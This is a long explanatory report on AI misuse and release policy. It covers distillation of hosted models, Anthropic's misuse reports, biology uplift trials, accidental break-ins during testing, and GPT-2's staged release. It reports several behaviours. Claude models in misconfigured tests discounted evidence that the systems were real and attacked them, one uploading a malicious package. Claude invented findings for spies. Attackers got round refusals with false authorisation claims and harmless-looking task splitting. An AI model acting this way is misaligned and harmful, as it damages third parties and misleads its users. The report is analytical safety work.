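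LawZero has not yet shown that the design works. LawZero's *Research* describes an experiment on existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Researchers disturbed the models' internal processing at one sentence and asked them which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. The result may help researchers understand whether a model can detect that it is in training, but the experiment did not test a predictor trained by LawZero's new method.

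Bengio described two tests of LawZero's method. In the first, LawZero would use it to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would fine-tune a larger existing model with the method and see whether deception falls as training continues. Fine-tuning is cheaper than training a model of that size from scratch. The second test would also produce a more capable system than the first, but without the mathematical guarantee.

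Both tests also have to show that the new method does not make a model less capable. In LawZero's early experiments, however, most open-weight models scored lower on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to the benchmarks. If a fine-tuned Scientist AI scores lower, the cause might therefore be a flaw in the original model rather than the new method.

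LawZero aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. If the first guardrail is a fine-tuned version of a public model, publishing its weights would add little risk, since a malicious builder could already download the original. Deciding whether to publish weights will be harder if LawZero or a partner trains a large predictor from scratch and it is as capable as Bengio hopes.

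## Copying a hosted model by training on its answers

A provider can keep a model's weights private, but customers can still distil the model by training another one on its answers. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student.

Most distillation is ordinary engineering. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models, suggests in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this practice helped Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet overtake the larger Claude Opus for a time.

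Researchers also distil models they don't own. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models.

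### Abilities without the safeguards

A student can gain some of the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, including the trained refusals. Suppose a company trains a student on 100,000 of the teacher's answers about programming. None of the company's requests was dangerous, so the answers include no refusals. The student gets better at programming but learns nothing about when to decline. The company can add refusals and filters, but the teacher's provider doesn't control whether it does.

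Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training an unsafeguarded model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers can make it better at harmful tasks, so withholding dangerous answers only partly prevents misuse.

Copying a leading model takes a capable student model, many chips and skilled engineers. Lambert notes that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a student model worse. A lone fraudster is therefore unlikely to succeed, but can download a copy if a company such as DeepSeek or Moonshot makes one and publishes its weights.

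### Anthropic's accusation of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers that spread requests across many accounts. It says one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

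The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. Moonshot also targeted its skill at analyzing data and interpreting images. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and reply to politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censors would accept.

Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans and was still going on when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

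These details make the accusation plausible, but outsiders cannot check the counts because Anthropic did not publish the account records behind them. Its post includes no reply from the three companies. DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about a similar accusation from OpenAI that month, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

In a memo on 12 February to the US House committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American companies (Taipei Times, 2026). It said users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers for distillation.

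### Later cases

Anthropic later reported much larger figures. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, and in September its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported on seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
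| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | – |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. Those customers thought they were using a Chinese model, and some sent passwords, company documents or police data that reached Anthropic.

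The Z.ai case is the most relevant to safety. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Fable's safeguards against hacking hindered this, so Z.ai switched to another American company's top model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's staff chose both models because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

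GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model that can write working browser attacks, and other people have since removed its refusals. If Anthropic's account is right, safeguarded hosted models helped a company build a model that anyone can now run without safeguards. But nobody has shown how much of GLM-5.3's hacking skill came from copying. The episode also shows that one provider's precautions can send a copier to a less careful competitor.

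### The US government's response

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, warned in a memo that foreign distillation campaigns let copiers deliberately strip out security protections, according to ASIS International. In July, he accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this and pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

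US officials also raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific, according to AsiaOne.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China's Commerce Ministry said the accusation had no basis in fact or law, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026) reports.

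The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may explain why GPT-5 is listed, but the list is weak evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1.

By mid-October the United States had not put any of these companies on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

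### How much of the catching up copying explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies' work disagreed and said better engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

In February, Lambert estimated the scale of the copying. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 team had fine-tuned its model on about 20 billion, so this was enough to improve a model noticeably. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. Lambert concluded that copying was a reasonable concern for Anthropic but not crucial to the Chinese companies' success.

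The September counts total about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total, so February's estimate of the benefit may now be too low. But the benefit doesn't grow in proportion to the number of exchanges. The companies used many of the exchanges to grade answers or clean data. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* reports that by August, fine-tuning sets of this kind usually contained about a million requests.

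Copied answers help most when a model is starting to learn a subject it handles badly. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, where another model's answers can't replace the model's own attempts. Lambert therefore expects copying to matter less as developers put more computing power into reinforcement learning. He also thinks Fable 5 arrived too late to affect Kimi K3, a view that contradicts both Kratsios and the security agencies.

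Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues along similar lines and cites an experiment by DeepSeek, which trained one version of its R1 reasoning model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The training worked, though it was less efficient and the resulting model was less polished. Beren works for Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other companies' models, and so has some interest in defending the practice.

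Copying may mainly save companies the trouble of producing good training data. American developers pay experts large sums to write solutions to difficult problems. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after visits to the accused companies, reports that China has no comparable industry and that one team found local suppliers' work too poor to use. It predicts that an end to copying would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies, because large technology groups have plenty of their own data. Anthropic's later accusations make it less convincing that independent companies would be affected most, because they attribute by far the most exchanges to Alibaba, one of China's largest technology groups.

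Epoch AI looked at how companies spend their computing power for signs that some were catching up with the leaders. A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, leaving a larger share of its computing power for the final training run. MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai did not. Epoch AI called the evidence inconclusive because it had data on only three companies.

The best test of how much copying matters is what happens when it gets harder. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next large model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the work blamed this partly on American companies' increasingly effective defences against copying, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, so the defences may have delayed it by about a month.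 The same person said that new US limits on computing power could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects to need at least twelve months between major models, instead of six, if it loses all its overseas computing power.

This is one anonymous account of one model, but it fits Lambert's and Beren's view that copying speeds up a company that is already capable. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, while GLM-5.5 was late.

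The companies making the accusations have a commercial interest in a larger estimate of how much copying helped. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with cheaper Chinese models, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for chip export controls it already supported. It wrote that the Chinese companies' progress depended "in significant part" on copied abilities, but did not measure how much. Lambert noted that the post discussed DeepSeek first, although DeepSeek had made by far the fewest requests, and thought this was because DeepSeek was the best-known name in the United States.

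### Defences, and what they cost other users

Anthropic now asks some customers to prove their identity if their accounts show signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because copiers often abused them. Honest students and small companies therefore face more delay and must hand over more personal information. Bans alone achieve little against a well-funded copier. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

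A single request usually looks harmless, so providers also look for unusual patterns of use, such as tens of thousands of similar requests from accounts that seem to work together. But honest customers can produce similar patterns, for example when a hospital group uses a model to sort 50,000 medical reports.

The hospital would at least notice a mistaken block, but the US agencies recommend that a provider subtly alter its answers when it suspects copying. If a provider did this to the hospital by mistake, the hospital could go on using worse answers without knowing it. Researchers who send a model thousands of similar questions to measure its accuracy or bias face the same risk.

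Another defence is to hide the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which makes especially good training material. Claude now shows a summary instead. Anthropic has also stopped new programming accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning. Honest users lose a way to check how the model reached an answer, and some developers lose flexibility. Lambert recalls that early research on reasoning relied on the steps Gemini showed before Google hid them, probably for fear of distillation.

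Sharing information helps providers spot a copier that spreads its requests across several companies. Anthropic shares technical signs of copying with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. But if one provider shares a mistaken suspicion about a customer, that customer could have trouble with several providers at once.

None of these measures works well against companies that buy saved conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct copying may be easier to stop. The person in a saved conversation may have been a genuine customer with an ordinary question, and may not know that a reseller kept a copy.

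### Why hosting delays unsafe copies but does not prevent them

Hosting a model slows copiers down. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets all its abilities at once and only has to remove the refusals. A company that copies a hosted model has to collect answers and train its own model on them, and it gets only some of the original's abilities. The provider can also make this process slower and more expensive. Z.ai's trouble with Fable suggests that strong safeguards against misuse can also protect the most dangerous skills from direct copying.

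Restricting who may use a hosted model makes copying harder still. As of September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempt to copy Mythos 5, which is not open to the general public. Yet about five months after Mythos 5 appeared, Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which matched it at hacking. Moonshot may have learned from other Claude models, but it apparently did not need answers from Mythos 5. Other developers can now run K3.1 Pro on their own machines and train on its answers, and no provider can detect them or cut them off.

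## Attacks and accidents with safeguarded models, 2025 and 2026

A provider that hosts a model can see how people use it, so the most detailed public records of AI misuse come from hosted models. Anthropic has published several reports about people who used Claude for crime or spying while its safeguards were in place.

### Three operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole organisations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs by itself, to help break into networks, sort the stolen files and work out from victims' finances how much to demand. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

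This criminal was probably not a beginner, because Claude worked from written instructions about the criminal's preferred methods. But Anthropic thinks AI let one person do the work of a team. The instructions also contained a false claim that the work was authorised security testing, and Claude's trained refusals did not prevent the attacks. Anthropic banned the accounts, started building a detector for this kind of activity and shared technical clues with other organisations. It did not report an arrest or say whether any victim paid.

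The same report describes a much less skilled seller in the UK who, from January 2025, advertised ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged from the seller's use of Claude that this person seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without it. A competent programmer might also leave such work to an AI, but if the judgement is right, the seller would probably have had no ransomware of their own to sell without AI. The buyers needed even less skill. Anthropic banned the account and added ways to detect people making malware with Claude, but it could not recall the copies already sold.

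The third case was a spying operation by a professional group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes checking its findings.

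The spies told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and they divided the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. Their sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, exposed them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some intrusions may have continued, because there were signs that the group had passed its access to other teams.

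Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the spies had to check its results. They mostly used hacking tools that anyone can download, and a state could have hired more people to use them. AI therefore let this group work faster and at a larger scale, whereas it gave the ransomware seller an ability that the seller apparently lacked.

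### Later cases, and what the reports leave out

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says the spies' way of working has since spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some of the software needed to organise an attack this way is now free to download. One criminal, whom Anthropic suspects of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters, broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as evidence of a skilled group, but Anthropic no longer considers this reliable.

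Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse in that report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable and Mythos. Anthropic attributes this to the stronger models' safeguards against hacking. That is plausible, but the attackers may also have found the older models good enough, and Anthropic can only count the misuse it notices.

These reports are also selective because Anthropic picks its most notable cases and sees only what people do with Claude, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its monitoring works. For scams, fraud and blackmail, Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or serious they are. The reports are good evidence that people can misuse a safeguarded model, but they cannot show how often this happens or whether it is more common than misuse of open-weight models.

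### Requests that look harmless

One explanation for these failures is that the model had no information about what its output would be used for. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing emails, which lure people to harmful web pages. Such an email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to. To avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails.

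Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biology. Most questions that someone making a biological weapon would ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to be sure of not helping them. Propagandists, too, can ask a model for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the purpose. For most other misuse, they want the main defences to be outside the model, where attacks reach their victims. Email scanners, for example, work equally well against phishing emails written by people and by AI.

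North Korean workers used false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology companies, and their wages helped pay for weapons programmes. According to Anthropic, they used Claude to prepare for interviews and then to do the work, and some asked it what a program did or how to use an email application. Honest employees ask the same questions every day. Anthropic found the accounts by following up public reports and information from partners, because a typical request would not have revealed the fraud.

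The argument is weaker when users state a harmful purpose. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, models helped much less often when users said they wanted to cause harm than when they claimed to be researchers. Refusals therefore stop some people, mainly those who are careless or honest about what they want.

Even when a single request doesn't reveal its purpose, the provider may be able to infer it from the account's overall activity. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call this a notable potential advantage of hosted models, and expect it to be much easier than judging each request. The provider may have hundreds of requests to examine, and an attack that has already happened can show what they were for. When they wrote in 2024, there was little public evidence that such monitoring worked. The espionage case is some evidence that it can, because the overall pattern looked suspicious even though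 each task looked legitimate.

Judging whole accounts rather than single requests can greatly reduce false alarms. A provider with 10 million accounts, 100 of them run by attackers, would get about 1,000 false alarms from a detector that wrongly flags one honest account in 10,000. A team of analysts could check those. If each account sent 500 requests a month and the detector judged every request separately with the same error rate, it would raise about 500,000 false alarms a month. That is too many for people to check, and blocking all those requests automatically would annoy many honest customers.

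Monitoring can stop attackers before they use an account. In October 2024 a North Korean group that spreads malware through fake job offers created four Claude accounts. Anthropic's systems banned two of them immediately, partly because the group was using internet addresses that security researchers had already identified. The group abandoned the other two without sending a request. But it carried on elsewhere, and Anthropic cites outside researchers who found that the wider campaign had compromised more than 140 victims.

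More often, monitoring reveals an attack only after it has started. Attackers can also hide behind someone else's account. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic found that an attacker had stolen a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the provider, the requests seemed to come from a paying customer with a history of legitimate use. Resold access creates a similar problem, because one account may combine requests from many people.

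### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted models. The agency said that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the methods were not new. Ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

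Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, the month's total would have been about 1,600, more than eight times the spring level. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

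The timing suggests that AI caused at least part of the increase, which began shortly after attackers got much stronger downloadable models, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. The British agency's description of the attackers' tools is more direct evidence.

It is much harder to say how much of the increase came from any one release. The British warning does not give separate shares for cheap open models and resold access to hosted ones. Developers' decisions to publish weights would matter most if open models caused most of the increase. If resold access were the larger cause, keeping weights private would not be enough, and providers would need better checks on who uses their accounts.

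Investigators think many of the Japanese breaches involved AI, but the figures cover all unauthorised access. They may also exaggerate the number of separate attacks, because a single break-in at a software supplier can affect hundreds of customers, as in the ShinyHunters case, and each may have to file a report. The FBI's warning concerns targets, and many targeted organisations are never breached.

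Investigations that identify the model used in each attack would provide better evidence. After an attack on a hospital, for example, a provider can search its records to see whether a customer was responsible. Open-weight models leave no such records, so even a careful count could miss some of the harm they cause.

The finding that ordinary security would have stopped nearly all of these attacks supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defences outside the model. But it is little help to a small clinic with no security staff. Attackers might once have ignored such a clinic because it wasn't worth their time, and that becomes less likely as attacks take less effort.

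### Novices in a biology laboratory

Unlike attack records, a randomised trial can show what people would have achieved without AI, because only half of the group, chosen by chance, is given it. In biology, uncertainty about how much AI helps has already affected releases. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

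*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for four hours a day, over 39 sessions in the summer of 2025.

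The participants tried five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that laboratories routinely use to carry genes into cells. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff gave the participants goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

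| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who met the attendance requirement | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters for the three core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

AI did not make people noticeably more likely to complete the core tasks, and the groups with and without AI both did much worse than forecasters had expected. People with AI did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner. They also tended to get further before failing. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them, the AI group had a higher completion rate.

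Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, but the true effect could plausibly range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

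AI may have helped the participants so little because the models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and a novice could not easily spot the mistakes. The models did give good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. The ransomware seller could spot mistakes more easily, since a programmer can run a faulty program, show the error to the model and try again within seconds.

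We can't tell from the trial how much today's models would help. It used mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. By December 2026 these models were well over a year old and far behind the best ones. The participants also had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home, while a determined group could take much longer. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to find equipment and materials without attracting attention. They also did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

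The providers' safety filters were switched off during the trial, so they cannot explain why the AI group did no better. With mid-2025 models, the difficulty of laboratory work seems to have held novices back more than the filters would have. This could change if newer models make fewer mistakes or people learn to use them better.

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested people on biology tasks done on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with a technical background and programming skills did longer coding tasks, usually one each. Such studies are cheaper than laboratory studies and easier to repeat as models improve. But a novice who answers virology questions well with AI may still fail in a laboratory, so a large improvement on these tests would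 not contradict the results of Hong and colleagues.

### Break-ins during the companies' own tests

The harm described so far was intentional, but in 2026 leading developers also caused break-ins by accident. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports that by October, AI agents built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had broken into hundreds of business and government systems in the United States and Australia.

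The Anthropic cases happened during tests of Claude's hacking ability, in which a model attacks a simulated network that should have no connection to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which a setup error left Claude models connected to the internet. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation, so they attacked real systems as if these were part of the exercise. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people could have downloaded it.

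Anthropic blamed the models' behaviour as well as the setup. The models had evidence that the systems were real but discounted it and carried on recklessly, which Anthropic judged to be misaligned. In these four cases, it found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing.

The tests partly resemble the espionage case, because in both a false description of the situation made a harmful task seem acceptable. The spies lied to Claude that it was doing authorised security work, and the testers mistakenly told it that nothing around it was real. This supports the view that a model's safety depends on its surroundings. But part of the failure was in the model, because Claude could have noticed the testers' mistake, and a model that stopped to check whether a system was real would have done less damage.

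*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) report similar accidents at Meta and Google. These companies employ some of the world's best security engineers, so lack of skill cannot be the only cause of carelessness. Their staff also run far more dangerous tests than most people do, on stronger models, and one wrong network setting can cause an accident. Competition gives companies a reason to rush such tests, but it is only a guess that haste contributed to these accidents.

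OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September over safety concerns, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access. This basic precaution is probably cheap compared with training, and it would also have prevented the accidents at Anthropic.

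None of these accidents required anyone to remove a safeguard or copy a model, and companies that never publish weights can cause them. But publishing the weights of a strong hacking model lets many more organisations run the same kind of test. A small firm could use Kimi K3.1 Pro to look for weaknesses in its own network and send it into someone else's network through the same sort of mistake. The firm would probably have fewer people to notice the error, and the model's developer would not see it.

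### Predictions about the first large attack

Researchers have also tried to anticipate how AI might contribute to a much larger disaster. In October 2026 the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and ask which decisions led to it. The paper considers how mistakes by AI developers, companies that distribute models, and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

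Casper told Pazzanese that the group counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use similar thresholds. Tech Against Terrorism's register links AI to more than 70 deaths across many cases, but this total does not show that a major attack has happened.

In the same interview, Casper predicted that the first very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards. If he is right, three decisions that governments can influence already seem important: how well a developer protects and monitors a hosted model, whether it publishes weights, and whether download sites keep altered versions available.

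Some evidence suggests that closed models' safeguards are still too weak. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports a test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The office said in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. An attack takes more than a plan, though, and the laboratory trial showed that people can fail at the practical steps even with AI's help.

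Terrorist groups are already interested in AI, however. Juelich interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram in 2025 and early 2026, and they said the group had begun using AI years earlier. By Juelich's account, it now uses AI in combat and daily operations. The testimony is first-hand, but it doesn't show how much less the group would have achieved without AI.

Casper's prediction would be hard to prove wrong unless someone defined poor safeguards before the attack. Once a closed model has helped kill 50 people, almost everyone will consider its safeguards poor. The prediction would be easier to test if Casper listed the safeguards a well-protected model should have, such as account monitoring that can spot a plot split into harmless-looking requests. An attack that got past all of them would then count against the prediction.

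## Holding a model back: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

A developer that worries about misuse can delay a release or choose who gets the model. In 2019 OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to selected organisations. Both companies wanted to give others time to prepare, so whether holding the models back helped depends on how much time people gained and what they did with it.

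### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 could continue a piece of writing in a similar style, but it often drifted off topic, and any current chatbot is far better. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recount in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that OpenAI nevertheless feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes and published the smallest first.

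| Date in 2019 | Size of the published model |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and let some outside researchers study the larger versions. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own version of the largest model. This took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google gave them for free.

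The students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, which would make a partial release pointless. But they knew machine learning and did not have to pay for the computing. A seller of fake reviews would have needed the skill and the money, and might have found it cheaper to hire writers.

OpenAI's lead with the largest model therefore lasted about six months. OpenAI held back its own version for another 11 weeks, which probably achieved very little, since anyone could already download the students' model.

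In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Perhaps the danger was never great, or the delay helped, or nobody recognised the fake text. The last stage of the release probably made little difference, since readers found the largest version's writing only slightly more credible than the previous version's. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, they rated its credibility at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version.

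### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe judge whether publishing research will increase misuse by asking whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they have the skill and money to apply it. Publication most helps those who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Publishing a scientific insight mainly helps strong teams that had nearly found it, while publishing a model's weights helps people who could not have paid to train it.

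Defenders gain from a publication if they learn something new from it and can act on it. To act on it, they need an effective defence that can reach the people who need it at a reasonable cost.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that 5,000 hospitals use. Attackers may well find it themselves, because new flaws keep turning up in software and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. The program's maker can often write a fix within weeks. The fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to most of the hospitals. If the researcher warns the maker first and publishes later, defenders probably gain more than attackers.

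Now suppose the researcher has built a program that writes persuasive text. Publishing it would let many fraudsters use a tool that few of them could have built. Defenders could not send out a software update to fix the problem. People could become more suspicious of what they read, but then they would also doubt true reports.

An automatic detector might catch some of the fake text, but a forger could use a public detector to discard the articles it recognises. The researchers who built Grover, a fake-news generator from 2019, did this with their own detector and found that the remaining articles were harder to detect. The companies best placed to defend against fake text, such as Facebook, employ many AI researchers who could probably have worked out the technique without the publication.

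Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research is more likely than publishing software flaws to harm security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which may outweigh the harm. They reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, OpenAI's delay was still reasonable after the students replicated the model.

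An AI model that finds software flaws resembles both examples. People can fix each flaw, but perhaps not as fast as the model finds new ones. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can strike before users install the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports this from tests of GLM-5.3 on Firefox. People who argued for openness about software flaws assumed that defenders could fix the flaws and install the updates before attackers struck.

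### Structured access

Staged release controls only when people get a model. In 2022 Shevlane described an alternative called structured access, in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it under set conditions. OpenAI had already done this with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. The developer has to limit what people can do with the model and stop them from getting around those limits by altering or copying it. Shevlane therefore thought structured access worked best when the developer hosted the model.

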